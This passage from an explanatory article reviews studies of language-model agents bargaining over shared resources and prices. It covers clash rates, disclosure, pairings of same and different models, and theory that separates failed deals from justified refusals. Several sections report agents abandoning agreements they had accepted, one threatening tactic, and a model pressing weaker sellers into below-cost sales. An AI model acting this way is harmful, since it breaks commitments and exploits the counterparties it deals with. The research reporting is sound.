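Misunderstandings, labelled as conflicting beliefs about the situation, were almost as common, appearing in 38.8 per cent of failed rounds. Some arose simply because both agents had projects called a, b and c, but with different requirements. In one game, an agent said that project c needed two stone, and the other replied that it needed five gold and one wood. Each treated its own rules as the correct version of a shared list.

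Threats were rare, with threatening language labelled in 4.2 per cent of failed rounds and 2.4 per cent of all rounds. In one example, an agent promised to buy only six units of a resource if the other committed to four, and said it would otherwise buy all ten. The other agreed. Agents can be firm without making threats, though, so the low rate doesn't show that firmness caused few failures.

Early proposals caused a different kind of loss, because a proposal that both agents keep prevents a clash but can leave them stuck with a poor deal. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agents avoided a clash but left points unclaimed in 339 rounds that they could have improved on in the next round. They repeated exactly the same purchases after 29.2 per cent of these rounds. They also tended to propose specific purchases for each other in their first message, before learning what the other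 needed. In the opening round of these games, the other agent followed 20.4 per cent of such proposals exactly.

### What disclosure changes

If agents clashed only because they didn't know each other's needs, telling them should end the clashes. Yao and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects before they talked. Across 120 games, the failure rate was 8.1 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent when the projects were private. Even if all the rounds were independent, which they are not, that difference would be only slightly larger than its margin of error.

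Disclosure removed nearly all the confusion about projects. The share of rounds labelled as having conflicting beliefs fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent, while the share labelled as having abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. The agents also stuck to their early plans more often. After a suboptimal round without a clash, they repeated the same purchases 46.7 per cent of the time, up from 23.1 per cent. The share of rounds that reached the joint best was 50.0 per cent with disclosure and 52.9 per cent without it.

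Under strong conflict, the benefit of disclosure seemed to depend on memory. Disclosure cut failures from 11.2 to 3.8 per cent when both agents remembered earlier rounds, but only from 22.5 to 18.8 per cent when one agent's memory was wiped after each round. Companies that deal with each other regularly may therefore gain more from sharing information if their agents keep a record of past deals.

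In smaller tests, telling Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin by sharing their project details cut failures under strong conflict from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent over 20 games. Telling them instead to reason about the other side's goals lowered the share of rounds that reached the best joint outcome from 20.7 to 16.3 per cent. With only 20 games, the second difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that thinking more about the opponent helps.

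Volunteering information didn't separate good rounds from bad ones in the main experiment either. Agents revealed details of their projects unprompted in 56.8 per cent of failed rounds and 53.0 per cent of rounds that reached the joint best. Dividing up the resources was a much clearer sign of success. In one such round, an agent said it would take all the glass, and the other took the rubies. The label for this behaviour appeared in 43.9 per cent of the best rounds and 1.6 per cent of failed ones, although part of that gap comes from the label's definition, which requires both agents to keep to the division.

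### Firmness or a lost agreement

Two agents can lose a deal because both insist on their demands, or because one of them fails to carry out an agreement. Both cases look the same in a record that contains only the final demands. A tester who also has the messages can compare each agent's last stated plan with what it submitted:

| Last stated plans | Submitted demands | Likely cause of the clash |
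|---|---|---|
| Don't fit, and both agents know it | As stated | Both held firm |
| Don't fit, but at least one agent thinks they do | As stated | A misunderstanding |
| Fit | Higher than stated | An abandoned agreement |

Only clashes in the first row are evidence of firmness, because they are the only ones in which both agents know that their demands are incompatible. Counting the others would make a forgetful agent look firm.

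An agent can also abandon an agreement deliberately. In another round from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, an agent proposed taking six of the ten stone, and the other accepted and submitted a purchase that included four. The first agent then calculated that ten stone would earn it 27 points, announced that it would take them all, and did. But the other agent had already submitted and could no longer give way, so asking for ten could only earn zero, whereas six would have earned 18. The first agent also wrongly assumed that the other could still get its stone. A firm negotiator who understood the situation would have taken six.

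Rerunning the last step can help distinguish forgetting from deliberate betrayal. The tester gives the agent the same conversation many times and asks for its final demand. In half the runs, the tester adds a sentence restating the agreed amounts. If the agent keeps the agreement only when reminded, it had probably forgotten the terms. If it asks for more even with the reminder, the agreement needs to be binding, as in Feltovich and Swierzbinski's contracts version.

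Some language models also make inconsistent offers in ordinary haggling. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer run by the older model GPT-4o-mini that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480. A seller might read the falling offers as toughness and walk away. The five older models tested could talk freely and closed about 70 to 88 per cent of deals on average, but the study had no version without talk, so these figures can't show how much talking helped.

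Firmness and forgetfulness also combine differently across two agents. Firmness causes an impasse only if both agents hold out, whereas forgetfulness can break an agreement if either agent asks for too much. Suppose each agent independently asks for too much after 10 per cent of agreements, and any excess ruins the deal. The pair then loses 19 per cent of its agreements. If each agent instead held out independently in 10 per cent of clashes, only 1 per cent of clashes would end in impasse.

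If talk leads to an agreement in a share a of encounters, a share b of those agreements fail, and a share h of the remaining encounters end in impasse, then

impasse rate = a × b + (1 − a) × h.

With a = 0.8, b = 0.19 and h = 0.5, the impasse rate is about 25 per cent. Making the agents less firm, so that h falls to 0.25, lowers it to about 20 per cent. Making agreements binding while h stays at 0.5 lowers it to 10 per cent.

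The gain could be smaller for Yao and colleagues' agents. If binding agreements had prevented every failure labelled as abandonment, the overall failure rate would have fallen from 15.7 to about 9 per cent. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because many of the labelled statements were hints that the other agent had never accepted, and a contract can enforce only what both sides have agreed to.

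## Same model or different models on the two sides

Running both purchasing agents on the same language model could make agreement easier or harder. Copies share focal points, so each may ask for what the other expects. But they also share biases, and if a model asks for 60 whichever company it represents, two copies will always demand a total of 120, which is more than there is to divide, and never get a deal.

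Two copies of the same model make compatible demands if they share by contribution, because their claims of 60 and 40 add up to 100, but not if each favours its own side, even though both then follow the same rule. A shared norm therefore prevents an impasse only if it gives the two roles compatible claims.

Replacing one copy with a different model can cause a clash, as when an agent that shares by contribution meets one that shares equally. It can also remove a clash, as in the table, where a self-serving agent that asks for 60 as the larger buyer and 50 as the smaller is paired with a cautious agent that asks for 50 and 40 in those roles.

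| Larger buyer's agent | Smaller buyer's agent | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | Self-serving | 60 + 50 | Incompatible |
| Cautious | Cautious | 50 + 40 | 10 left unclaimed |
| Self-serving | Cautious | 60 + 40 | Exact fit |
| Cautious | Self-serving | 50 + 50 | Exact fit |

A simple equation connects the four matches. If agent A always demands A1 in the first role and A2 in the second, and agent B demands B1 and B2, then

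(A1 + B2) + (B1 + A2) = (A1 + A2) + (B1 + B2).

The left side adds up the claims in the two mixed matches, and the right side does the same for the two self-play matches. If each model divides 100 exactly with its own copy, a mixed pair cannot do better, because any excess in one assignment of roles comes with an equal shortfall in the other. If both models overclaim against their own copies, a mixed pair's claims must exceed 100 in at least one assignment. Mixing helps most when one model overclaims and the other leaves room for it.

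### Similar models earn more from dividing a dollar

Potter and colleagues tested 276 pairings of models in their five-round demand game, including 23 in which a model played a copy of itself. The models came from eight families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. To measure how alike two models were inside, the researchers fed both the same 1,000 passages of general text and recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) at the end of each passage. The similarity score is high if passages that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

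The score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged it over every combination of layers, so even a model compared with itself scores below 1. The measured scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. Models from the same family were usually more alike than models from different families, but the lowest score was between two models in Google's Gemma 3 family, so a shared brand name doesn't reliably indicate similarity.

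For each one-unit rise in similarity, an agent earned $0.44 more over the five rounds (95 per cent confidence interval $0.21 to $0.67). No two pairings differed by a full unit. The fitted line predicts that each agent earns about $1.52 in the least similar pairing and $1.88 in the most similar, a difference of about $0.36, or $0.07 a round. With equal splits and no clashes, each would earn $2.50. When the researchers measured similarity with maths problems or questions about common falsehoods instead of general text, the estimates were smaller, between $0.23 and $0.26.

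You can't tell from earnings how often the agents clashed, because an agent can also lose money by asking for too little. Potter and colleagues print one match in which both problems occurred. In the first round, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium asked for 40 cents and Gemma-3-1B asked for 50, which left 10 cents unclaimed. In the next round they asked for 45 and 75 cents, and both got nothing.

Earnings can only give an upper limit on the incompatibility rate. On the fitted line, the least similar pair together earns about 61 cents a round, so they can't clash in more than 39 per cent of rounds. But they might never clash and instead ask for about 30 cents each. The limit for the most similar pair is 25 per cent. Similar models may therefore clash less, or they may leave less money unclaimed by asking for more when it is safe. Potter and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher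 could count the clashes.

Differences in ability don't seem to explain the result. The analysis gave each model its own effect on earnings, and the link remained when the researchers also controlled for the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving. In a combined analysis of the cooperation games, they also controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from one family, shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor, but going from the least to the most similar pair raised results by only 0.06 standard deviations.

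The link was strongest for similarity in the models' early layers. Potter and colleagues take this to suggest that two models cooperate better if they share a basic grounding in words and meanings. This shared grounding could help in their game because each agent read the other's explanation after every round.

### Different models clash less over a shared pool

The pairings in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* suggest the opposite. The table shows how often two agents' combined purchases from the common pool exceeded the supply after they had talked. Each figure comes from 40 four-round games.

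| Pairing | Strong conflict | Moderate conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with its copy | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with its copy | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 with its copy | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

Under strong conflict, every mixed pair failed less often than either of its models did in self-play. On average, mixed pairs failed in 19 per cent of rounds and pairs of copies in 30.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues observe that this gap narrows as the agents' goals become more compatible. It narrows in percentage points, but mixed pairs had roughly 40 per cent fewer failures than pairs of copies at all three levels of conflict.

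The experiment is too small to measure these differences precisely. If each four-round game counts as one observation, the 11.5-point gap under strong conflict has a margin of error of nearly 11 points, and the gap for any single pairing could be due to chance. The evidence that mixed pairs do better as a group is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular pair of models.

Mixed pairs had an advantage almost entirely because their purchases clashed less often. When the purchases fitted, mixed pairs made no better deals than copies did. Under strong conflict, dividing each pairing's average score by its share of successful rounds gives about 90 per cent of the best joint score for both copies and mixed pairs.

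One possible reason is that one model in a mixed pair is softer than the other. Suppose each agent makes either a large or a small claim, and they clash only if both claims are large. If A makes a large claim with probability a and B with probability b, and they choose independently, the clash rates are

- a² for two copies of A;
- b² for two copies of B;
- ab for A against B.

The mixed rate always lies between the two self-play rates. It is also below their midpoint by (a − b)²/2, so mixing two such models lowers the average risk. But softness can't explain a mixed rate below both self-play rates. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, this mathematical model predicts failures in about 26 per cent of rounds under strong conflict, while the observed rate was 10.6 per cent.

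Copies must therefore clash more than independent choices would, or different models must clash less. Two copies may draw the same conclusion from the same conversation. For example, each may conclude that the other side will leave the stone alone, so both buy it. Two different models may be more likely to want different resources or to give way at different moments. Yao and colleagues say their results are consistent with behavioural diversity helping when goals conflict, but they didn't test how it helps.

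### When buyers and sellers take turns

In the haggling experiments by Oh and colleagues, a buyer and a seller take turns naming prices and make a deal only if one accepts the other's offer. The older models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in every type of market, and GPT-4o did so in four of five, but GPT-4o-mini was an exception. The researchers suggest that models with similar architecture or training may have compatible styles.

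Sellers that readily accept low prices in one series can't explain all of the same-series advantage. If Gemini sellers did this, Gemini buyers would close more deals within their own series, but GPT-4o buyers would also do better against Gemini sellers. In most markets, GPT-4o buyers instead did better against GPT models, although GPT-4o-mini shows that the same-series advantage isn't universal.

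With stronger models, the advantage of using the same model series on both sides nearly disappears because almost every negotiation ends in a deal. Oh and colleagues also had buyers run by newer models negotiate with a seller run by DeepSeek-V3.2. In negotiations over single products, the DeepSeek-V3.2 buyer closed 100 per cent of deals, Sonnet 4.5 closed 99.8 per cent and GPT-5.1 closed 99.6 per cent. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each closed about 89 per cent.

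The buyer's strategy made far more difference than its model. In another version, a formula set the buyer's offers, which started at half its budget and rose steadily to the full amount. The DeepSeek buyer then closed only 12.2 per cent of deals with a seller running the same model, because the seller tended to quit early. So two companies that use the same model can still have incompatible agents if one adds its own pricing rule.

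In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer and a seller who negotiate the size of an order and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. The two sides exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The researchers ran each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba against a copy of itself. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of 2,160 negotiations, and the most capable model from each company agreed every time.

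When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the split depended on the developer. Buyers averaged 40 per cent of the gains among OpenAI's models, 50 per cent among Google's and 70 per cent among Alibaba's Qwen models. If the agents had to demand those shares simultaneously, a Qwen buyer would ask for 70 per cent and an OpenAI seller for 60, which together exceed the gains available. With the roles reversed, an OpenAI buyer would ask for 40 per cent and a Qwen seller for 30, leaving 30 per cent unclaimed. Agents that take turns can resolve such a mismatch by adjusting the split.

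Liang and Xu then paired the three companies' top models with one another, running 480 negotiations for each pairing. Swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's top model kept 27 per cent of the gains as a seller, close to the 30 per cent that sellers averaged when Qwen models faced their own copies. Google's top model got 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. A company that checked only whether its agent closed deals would miss these differences.

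Agents in self-play nearly always reached agreement, but they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Many of these negotiations would probably fail if the supplier's offer lapsed after two rounds. Some agents would also have done better to walk away. The weakest model from each company belonged to a group that accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations.

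### Why the results disagree

The four experiments differ in several ways that affect how much a shared model can help.

| Study | Offers | Roles | Sees the other's private reasoning | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Simultaneous | Identical | Yes, after each round | Money earned |
| Yao and colleagues | Simultaneous, after talk | Different projects | No | Failed rounds, joint score |
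| Oh and colleagues | In turn | Buyer and seller | No | Deals, buyer's benefit |
| Liang and Xu | In turn | Buyer and seller | No | Deals, gains and their division |

Predicting the other side matters most when agents make offers simultaneously, because neither can revise its claim after seeing the other's. When agents take turns, accepting an offer guarantees that their claims are compatible. Different norms then cause an impasse only if neither agent concedes before time runs out or one of them quits.

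Roles affect which norms can help prevent incompatible demands. In Potter and colleagues' game, both players have the same role, so a model that always makes the same demand is compatible with its copy only if it asks for half or less. A buyer and a seller have different roles, so two copies can agree on an uneven split such as 70–30. Yao and colleagues' agents have different projects, but neither has an obvious claim to go first, so two copies that both tend to take the lead could obstruct each other.

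Similar models may benefit more than different ones from seeing each other's reasoning, because they might find it easier to interpret. Yao and colleagues' agents could read each other's messages but not each other's private notes. Similar models therefore had less to learn from, but they could still clash if they tended to react in the same way.

Ability probably matters more when agents have to carry out a complicated plan than when they only name a number. Without conflict, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 failed more often together than two copies of GPT-5 Mini did. GPT-5 Mini gained nothing from having a different model as its partner, and Qwen 3.5 made more mistakes. Under strong conflict, mixing models seems to have helped more than the weaker partner hurt.

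Even the same agents could produce both patterns if researchers measured different outcomes. Suppose a mixed pair clashes in 10 per cent of rounds and otherwise claims 70 of the 100 available, while two copies clash in 25 per cent of rounds and otherwise claim all 100. If a clash earns nothing, the mixed pair averages 63 and the copies average 75, so the copies would look better in a study of earnings but worse in a study of clashes.

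### Separating shared norms from ability

A tester can find out which of these explanations is right by varying norms and ability separately. The experiment needs a strong model, a weak model and a third model from another company that is about as capable as the strong one. The tester uses instructions or extra training to make two agents from each model, one that shares by contribution and one that shares equally. These six agents can fill the two purchasing roles in 36 combinations, including those that pair an agent with a copy of itself.

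The tester first checks that every agent can work out the claim its norm implies. The agents then play one round of the demand game without talking, and the tester records both claims, not just the payoffs.

If shared norms prevent clashes, a strong and a weak agent with the same norm should rarely clash. Two copies of the strong model should clash often if the larger buyer's agent follows a contribution norm and the smaller buyer's agent follows an equality norm. Ability can do little to resolve that disagreement in a single round without communication. It should help more when the tester repeats the experiment with messages or alternating offers, because a capable agent may notice the mismatch and suggest a compromise.

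If two different but equally capable models follow the same norm, a match between them should go as well as a match between copies of one model, unless sharing a model matters for some other reason. Copies may do better because they read each other's messages more accurately, or worse because they react to the same cues at the same time. The tester can check for the effect of shared cues by giving the two copies prompts that differ only in wording. If clashes become rarer, the shared cues were probably part of the problem.

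Each version of the experiment would take 4,140 negotiations, at 115 per combination. The tester could measure the overall effect of a shared norm with fewer, because that comparison is between the pooled results of one half of the combinations and those of the other half.

Norms that a tester assigns may not work like those that models learn in training, so a further experiment should use unmodified models and choose the pairs by their solo demands. In some pairs, the models would come from different companies but make nearly the same demands, and in others they would have similar ability but make different demands. The tester can then compare each pair's clash rate with the rate that their solo demands predict, first without messages and then with them.

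### If models become more alike

*The One-Word Census* found that models from different companies already give very similar answers to some simple questions. If their bargaining norms also converge, matches between different models will become more like self-play. Whether that lowers the risk of incompatible demands depends on the norm they converge on.

Suppose every purchasing agent shares either by contribution or equally. As the proportion of agents following the more common norm rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the clash rate between random pairs falls from 25 to 9 per cent.

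Suppose half the agents are self-serving and half are cautious, as in the table at the start of this section. A random pair again clashes 25 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of agents become self-serving, the rate rises to 81 per cent. If 90 per cent become cautious instead, only 1 per cent of pairs clash, but 81 per cent leave money unclaimed.

Similar models may also think of fewer options. When Potter and colleagues had pairs of models brainstorm before writing, more similar pairs tended to produce fewer distinct results, most clearly in haiku. Fewer options could hurt companies that negotiate over delivery dates and warranties as well as price, because a new idea may benefit both sides. But mixing models didn't help in Yao and colleagues' game. Under strong conflict, mixed pairs found the best joint outcome in 29 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for two copies of the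 same model.

A monoculture, in which most companies rely on the same model, also makes failures more likely to happen together. If 1,000 pairs of agents negotiate every day and each fails independently 5 per cent of the time, about 50 deals fail each day, and almost never more than 75. If all the agents instead react badly to something that happens one day in twenty, all 1,000 deals fail on that day and none fail on the others. The average impasse rate is the same, but a supplier that depends on those orders is in much greater danger when they all fail at once.

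A small software update could cause such a failure. Suppose a widely used model splits savings in proportion to contributions, and an update makes it round its claims up to whole numbers. Companies that contribute 57.5 and 42.5 per cent would claim 58 and 43, which add up to 101 per cent of the saving, so they would lose the deal. The same would happen to every pair with fractional contributions. A developer who checked the claims one at a time would probably accept 58 as a reasonable rounding of 57.5, but a single match between two copies of the model would reveal the problem.

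## Telling failed bargains from justified refusals to deal

The two purchasing agents always have a saving to share, so every impasse between them wastes money. In many other negotiations, no agreement would benefit both sides. If a part costs a supplier 90 and is worth only 80 to the buyer, their agents are right not to make a deal.

Suppose a tester runs 200 negotiations. In 80 of them, no agreement would leave both sides better off, and all 80 end without a deal. In the other 120, both sides could gain, but 24 still end without a deal. The raw no-deal rate is 52 per cent (104 of 200). The inefficient impasse rate, which counts only the negotiations in which both sides could have gained, is 20 per cent (24 of 120).

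The raw rate also depends on which cases the tester happens to include. If only 20 of the 200 had been hopeless and the agents still failed in 20 per cent of the rest, the raw rate would be 28 per cent, although the agents behaved exactly as before. And an agent that accepted any offer could bring the raw rate down to zero by making 80 bad deals. The tester therefore needs to sort the results four ways:

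| | Deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides could gain** | Successful bargain | Inefficient impasse |
| **No mutual gain exists** | False agreement | Warranted no-deal |

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, reports the false-agreement rate separately for this reason. A deal can also be bad when a good one was available, for example if a buyer with a limit of 90 pays 95 to a seller who would have taken 60. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) puts such deals in a separate category.

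### What a tester has to know

To classify a negotiation that ended without a deal, the tester needs both sides' true disagreement payoffs. Their stated limits are not enough, because a buyer's agent that claims it can't go above 70 may have permission to pay 90. The tester can set the payoffs in an experiment, but has to estimate them for real negotiations, perhaps from what each company did next. If the buyer later bought the same part elsewhere for 75, its alternative during the first talks was probably a price close to that, unless the second supplier only made its offer after those talks had failed.

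The tester also needs the set of feasible agreements. *PieArena* (2026) defines it as the outcomes that avoid every party's deal-breakers and leave each party strictly better off than its best alternative. The gain has to be strict because a party that would only break even may prefer to avoid the risk and effort of a deal. When a negotiation covers several issues, checking only one can give the wrong answer. A buyer who will pay at most 70 and a seller who wants at least 75 can still agree if the buyer would pay 10 more for delivery a week earlier and the earlier delivery costs the seller 2.

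The judgement also depends on what each side knew at the time, since an agent can't be blamed for missing a deal it had no way of finding. How the talks ended matters too. *TERMS-Bench* records whether the agent left, the other side left or time ran out. An agent that haggles over a hopeless case until the other side gives up has reached the right result without recognising that it was right. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* goes further and doesn't count a timeout in a hopeless case as correct.

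The tester should first check that negotiations recorded as failures really ended without a deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 free-text negotiations by a small Llama model, three of which the scoring program marked as failures. In one of the three, the agents had settled on 60 units and 40 but never wrote the word "ACCEPT". In another, an agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the wrong line. In the third, an agent accepted its own proposal. At least two of the three failures were therefore agreements.

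### When neither side knows the other's limit

Private information makes it harder to tell a failed bargain from a justified refusal, because sensible bargainers can miss a deal both would have wanted, as in the price-naming game that Valley and colleagues studied. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models that game with a sealed bid from the buyer and a sealed asking price from the seller.

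Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and any trade takes place halfway between the two offers. The game has an equilibrium in which both offers are linear:

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12,

asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.617, and a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65, so they fail to trade even though a sale would have created a gain of 0.2.

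The buyer has a good reason not to bid more. Asking prices in this equilibrium are spread evenly between 0.25 and about 0.917, so a bid of 0.617 succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Raising the bid by 0.01 would add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a trade, and each extra trade would be worth about 0.18 to the buyer. But the higher bid would raise the price by 0.005 in the 55 per cent of cases where the buyer would have traded anyway. The expected benefit and the expected cost are both about 0.0028, so the buyer can't do better than 0.617.

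Half of all pairs could gain from a trade, but only the 28 per cent (9/32) with a gap of 1/4 or more do trade. Another 22 per cent of all pairs (7/32) could gain but don't trade, so 44 per cent of gainful trades fail even though neither side has made a mistake.

### Why better rules can't remove every failure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even a cleverer procedure than sealed offers cannot let every gainful trade go ahead. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose valuations are independent and private, can each take any value within a range, and leave it uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. If both are free to stay out, nobody subsidises them and each acts in their own interest, no set of rules has an equilibrium in which they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

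The obstacle is that getting both sides to report honestly requires outside money. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) starts from a scheme in which honesty is each side's best strategy. The buyer reports a value and the seller reports a cost. If the value is higher, they trade, and the buyer pays the reported cost while the seller receives the reported value. Neither can gain by lying, because a trader's own report affects whether they trade but not their price. With a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.6, however, the buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 0.8, so an outsider has to supply the missing 0.2. Averaged over all pairs, the shortfall is 1/6. An entry fee can't cover it, because a buyer with a value near zero expects almost no benefit from taking part and would refuse to pay.

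The threshold of 1/4 comes from the same constraint. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example, under any rules, the value must exceed the cost by an average of at least 1/2 among the pairs that trade. The average gap among all the pairs that could gain from trading is 1/3, so some of them must go without a deal. Excluding the pairs with the smallest gaps loses the fewest deals, and removing every pair with a gap below 1/4 raises the average for the rest to exactly 1/2. The equilibrium with sealed offers excludes exactly these pairs, so no other rules could produce a greater total gain or more deals.

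The theorem justifies fewer failed bargains than it may seem to. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost, any price in between suits every possible buyer and seller, so private information alone doesn't force an impasse. The purchasing agents know that they have 100 to share and that neither has anything to fall back on, so the theorem doesn't justify their incompatible demands. It might if each company had a secret offer from another supplier that could be worth more than the joint order.

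According to Ausubel and colleagues, the theorem also doesn't apply to uncertainty about how patient the other side is, and efficient trade may be possible when the two valuations are correlated. They add that competition shrinks the share of value lost, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/m² in a market with m buyers and m sellers.

The form of the uncertainty can affect whether any rules will complete every gainful trade. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 completes every gainful trade. But if there is even a small chance of every cost and value in between, no rules can do so.

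The theorem also assumes that people will shade their offers whenever it pays. People in Valley and colleagues' experiments talked before naming prices and did better than the theorem's supposed maximum. Language models that told each other their true limits could do better too, but a less honest opponent could exploit them.

### A measure for each kind of failure

A no-deal is a hindsight failure if someone who could see both sides' payoffs would have found an agreement that benefited both. It is an avoidable failure if good play would have produced a deal given what the two sides knew. With known payoffs, every hindsight failure is avoidable. With private information, a tester should report both:

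hindsight failure rate = failed gainful negotiations / all gainful negotiations;

avoidable failure rate = failures among the negotiations that the best play would have settled / all such negotiations.

The hindsight failure rate is the same as the inefficient impasse rate. To calculate the avoidable rate, the tester has to work out an equilibrium or an optimal rule for the payoffs used in the test. Suppose 1,600 pairs negotiate with values and costs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. On average, 800 pairs could gain from a deal, but only 450 reach one in the best equilibrium, because the value must exceed the cost by at least 1/4.

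| Agents | Failures with a large gap (of 450) | Failures with a small gap (of 350) | Hindsight rate | Avoidable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the equilibrium | 0 | 350 | 44% | 0% |
| Clash more haphazardly | 90 | 260 | 44% | 20% |

The two kinds of agent fail equally often, but only the second would benefit from better bargaining. The second kind also closes 90 small deals that equilibrium players would miss. The avoidable rate does not count these deals in the agents' favor, which is one reason to measure the total gain as well.

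Best play is sometimes hard to define. Ausubel and colleagues point out that each offer in the equilibrium reveals the valuation behind it. A buyer who sees an asking price of 0.65 can work out that the seller's cost is 0.6. In 22 per cent of all encounters, the two sides therefore know after opening the offers that a deal would benefit both, but the rules still require them to walk away. If both expected a chance to reopen talks, they would have a reason to make tougher first offers, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The tester should therefore compare agents with the best play under the rules they faced, rather than judging the moment they walk away on its own.

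A tester can identify some avoidable failures without computing an equilibrium. If an agent rejects a final offer that is better than its fallback, and no further rounds or future dealings can follow, it has lost a deal that was worth accepting on the information it had. The number of these cases is a minimum for the total number of avoidable failures.

### Missed deals and false agreements in haggling

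In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to distinguish failed bargains from justified refusals. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, each with a secret price limit, negotiated over a product for up to ten rounds. The agents could chat freely but had to make and accept offers through separate commands, so it was clear whether they had agreed. Each of five models from 2025 played both roles against every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated over 400 listings on which both sides could gain and 200 on which they couldn't, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

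The published rates for two of the buyers show how much the raw figure hides. The first column is calculated from them.

| Buyer | No deal, all listings | No deal where both could gain | Deal where no mutual gain existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 33% | 2.0% | About 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 42% | 13.6% | Under 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reach a deal about 1.3 times as often as o3 by the raw rate, but nearly seven times as often when a good deal was available. The raw rate also overstates o3's performance, because some of its extra deals should never have happened. As a buyer, o3 rarely overpaid, but it pressed weaker sellers into selling below cost. When no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold below cost in 11.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent.

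As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ground faster than any other model, yet it closed the fewest deals and kept the smallest share of the gains. It didn't miss deals by being too demanding. Bergemann and colleagues associate its low deal rate with a cautious style that led it to walk away more often, so making such an agent softer would probably not help.

The 44 per cent from the sealed-offer example does not justify these failures, because the price limits here followed a different pattern. For a second-hand item advertised at $200, the researchers drew the seller's limit from a range of $60 to $90 and the buyer's from a range of $40 to $210. A fixed price of $90 would be acceptable to every seller and complete 89 per cent of the gainful trades. The Amazon products in the same experiment often had narrower price ranges, which would change this share, so a tester needs to calculate the benchmark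 for each set of limits.

Training can shift an agent from one kind of error to the other. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model. As a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model kept a much larger share of the gains after this training. However, its deal rate on gainful listings fell from 97 to 49 per cent against GPT-4.1 and from 95 to 41 per cent against o3-mini. Reinforcement learning then brought its deal rate back up to 99 and 96 per cent, but the model lost most of the extra share.

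For the 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning also brought back false agreements. As a seller facing o3-mini, the model accepted losses in 4 per cent of hopeless cases before training, 0.25 per cent after imitation training, and 6.5 per cent after subsequent reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this rise to the reward, which gave an agent zero for its share of the gains whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. A developer who wants fewer impasses therefore has to penalise losses explicitly, or the agent may learn to close deals it should refuse.

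### A justified veto in a failed bargain

The same no-deal can be a justified refusal by one party and an avoidable failure by the group. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and a single no vote left everyone with the fallback. In one game the payoffs were:

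| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting party voted no because the offer would have left it 9 points worse off. It had already asked for a plan that benefited everyone, and the proposer could have chosen another plan that gave the proposer 57 points. The proposer asked for 77 instead and ended up with 41. A record of the vote alone would leave this out and make the requesting party look like the obstacle to a deal.

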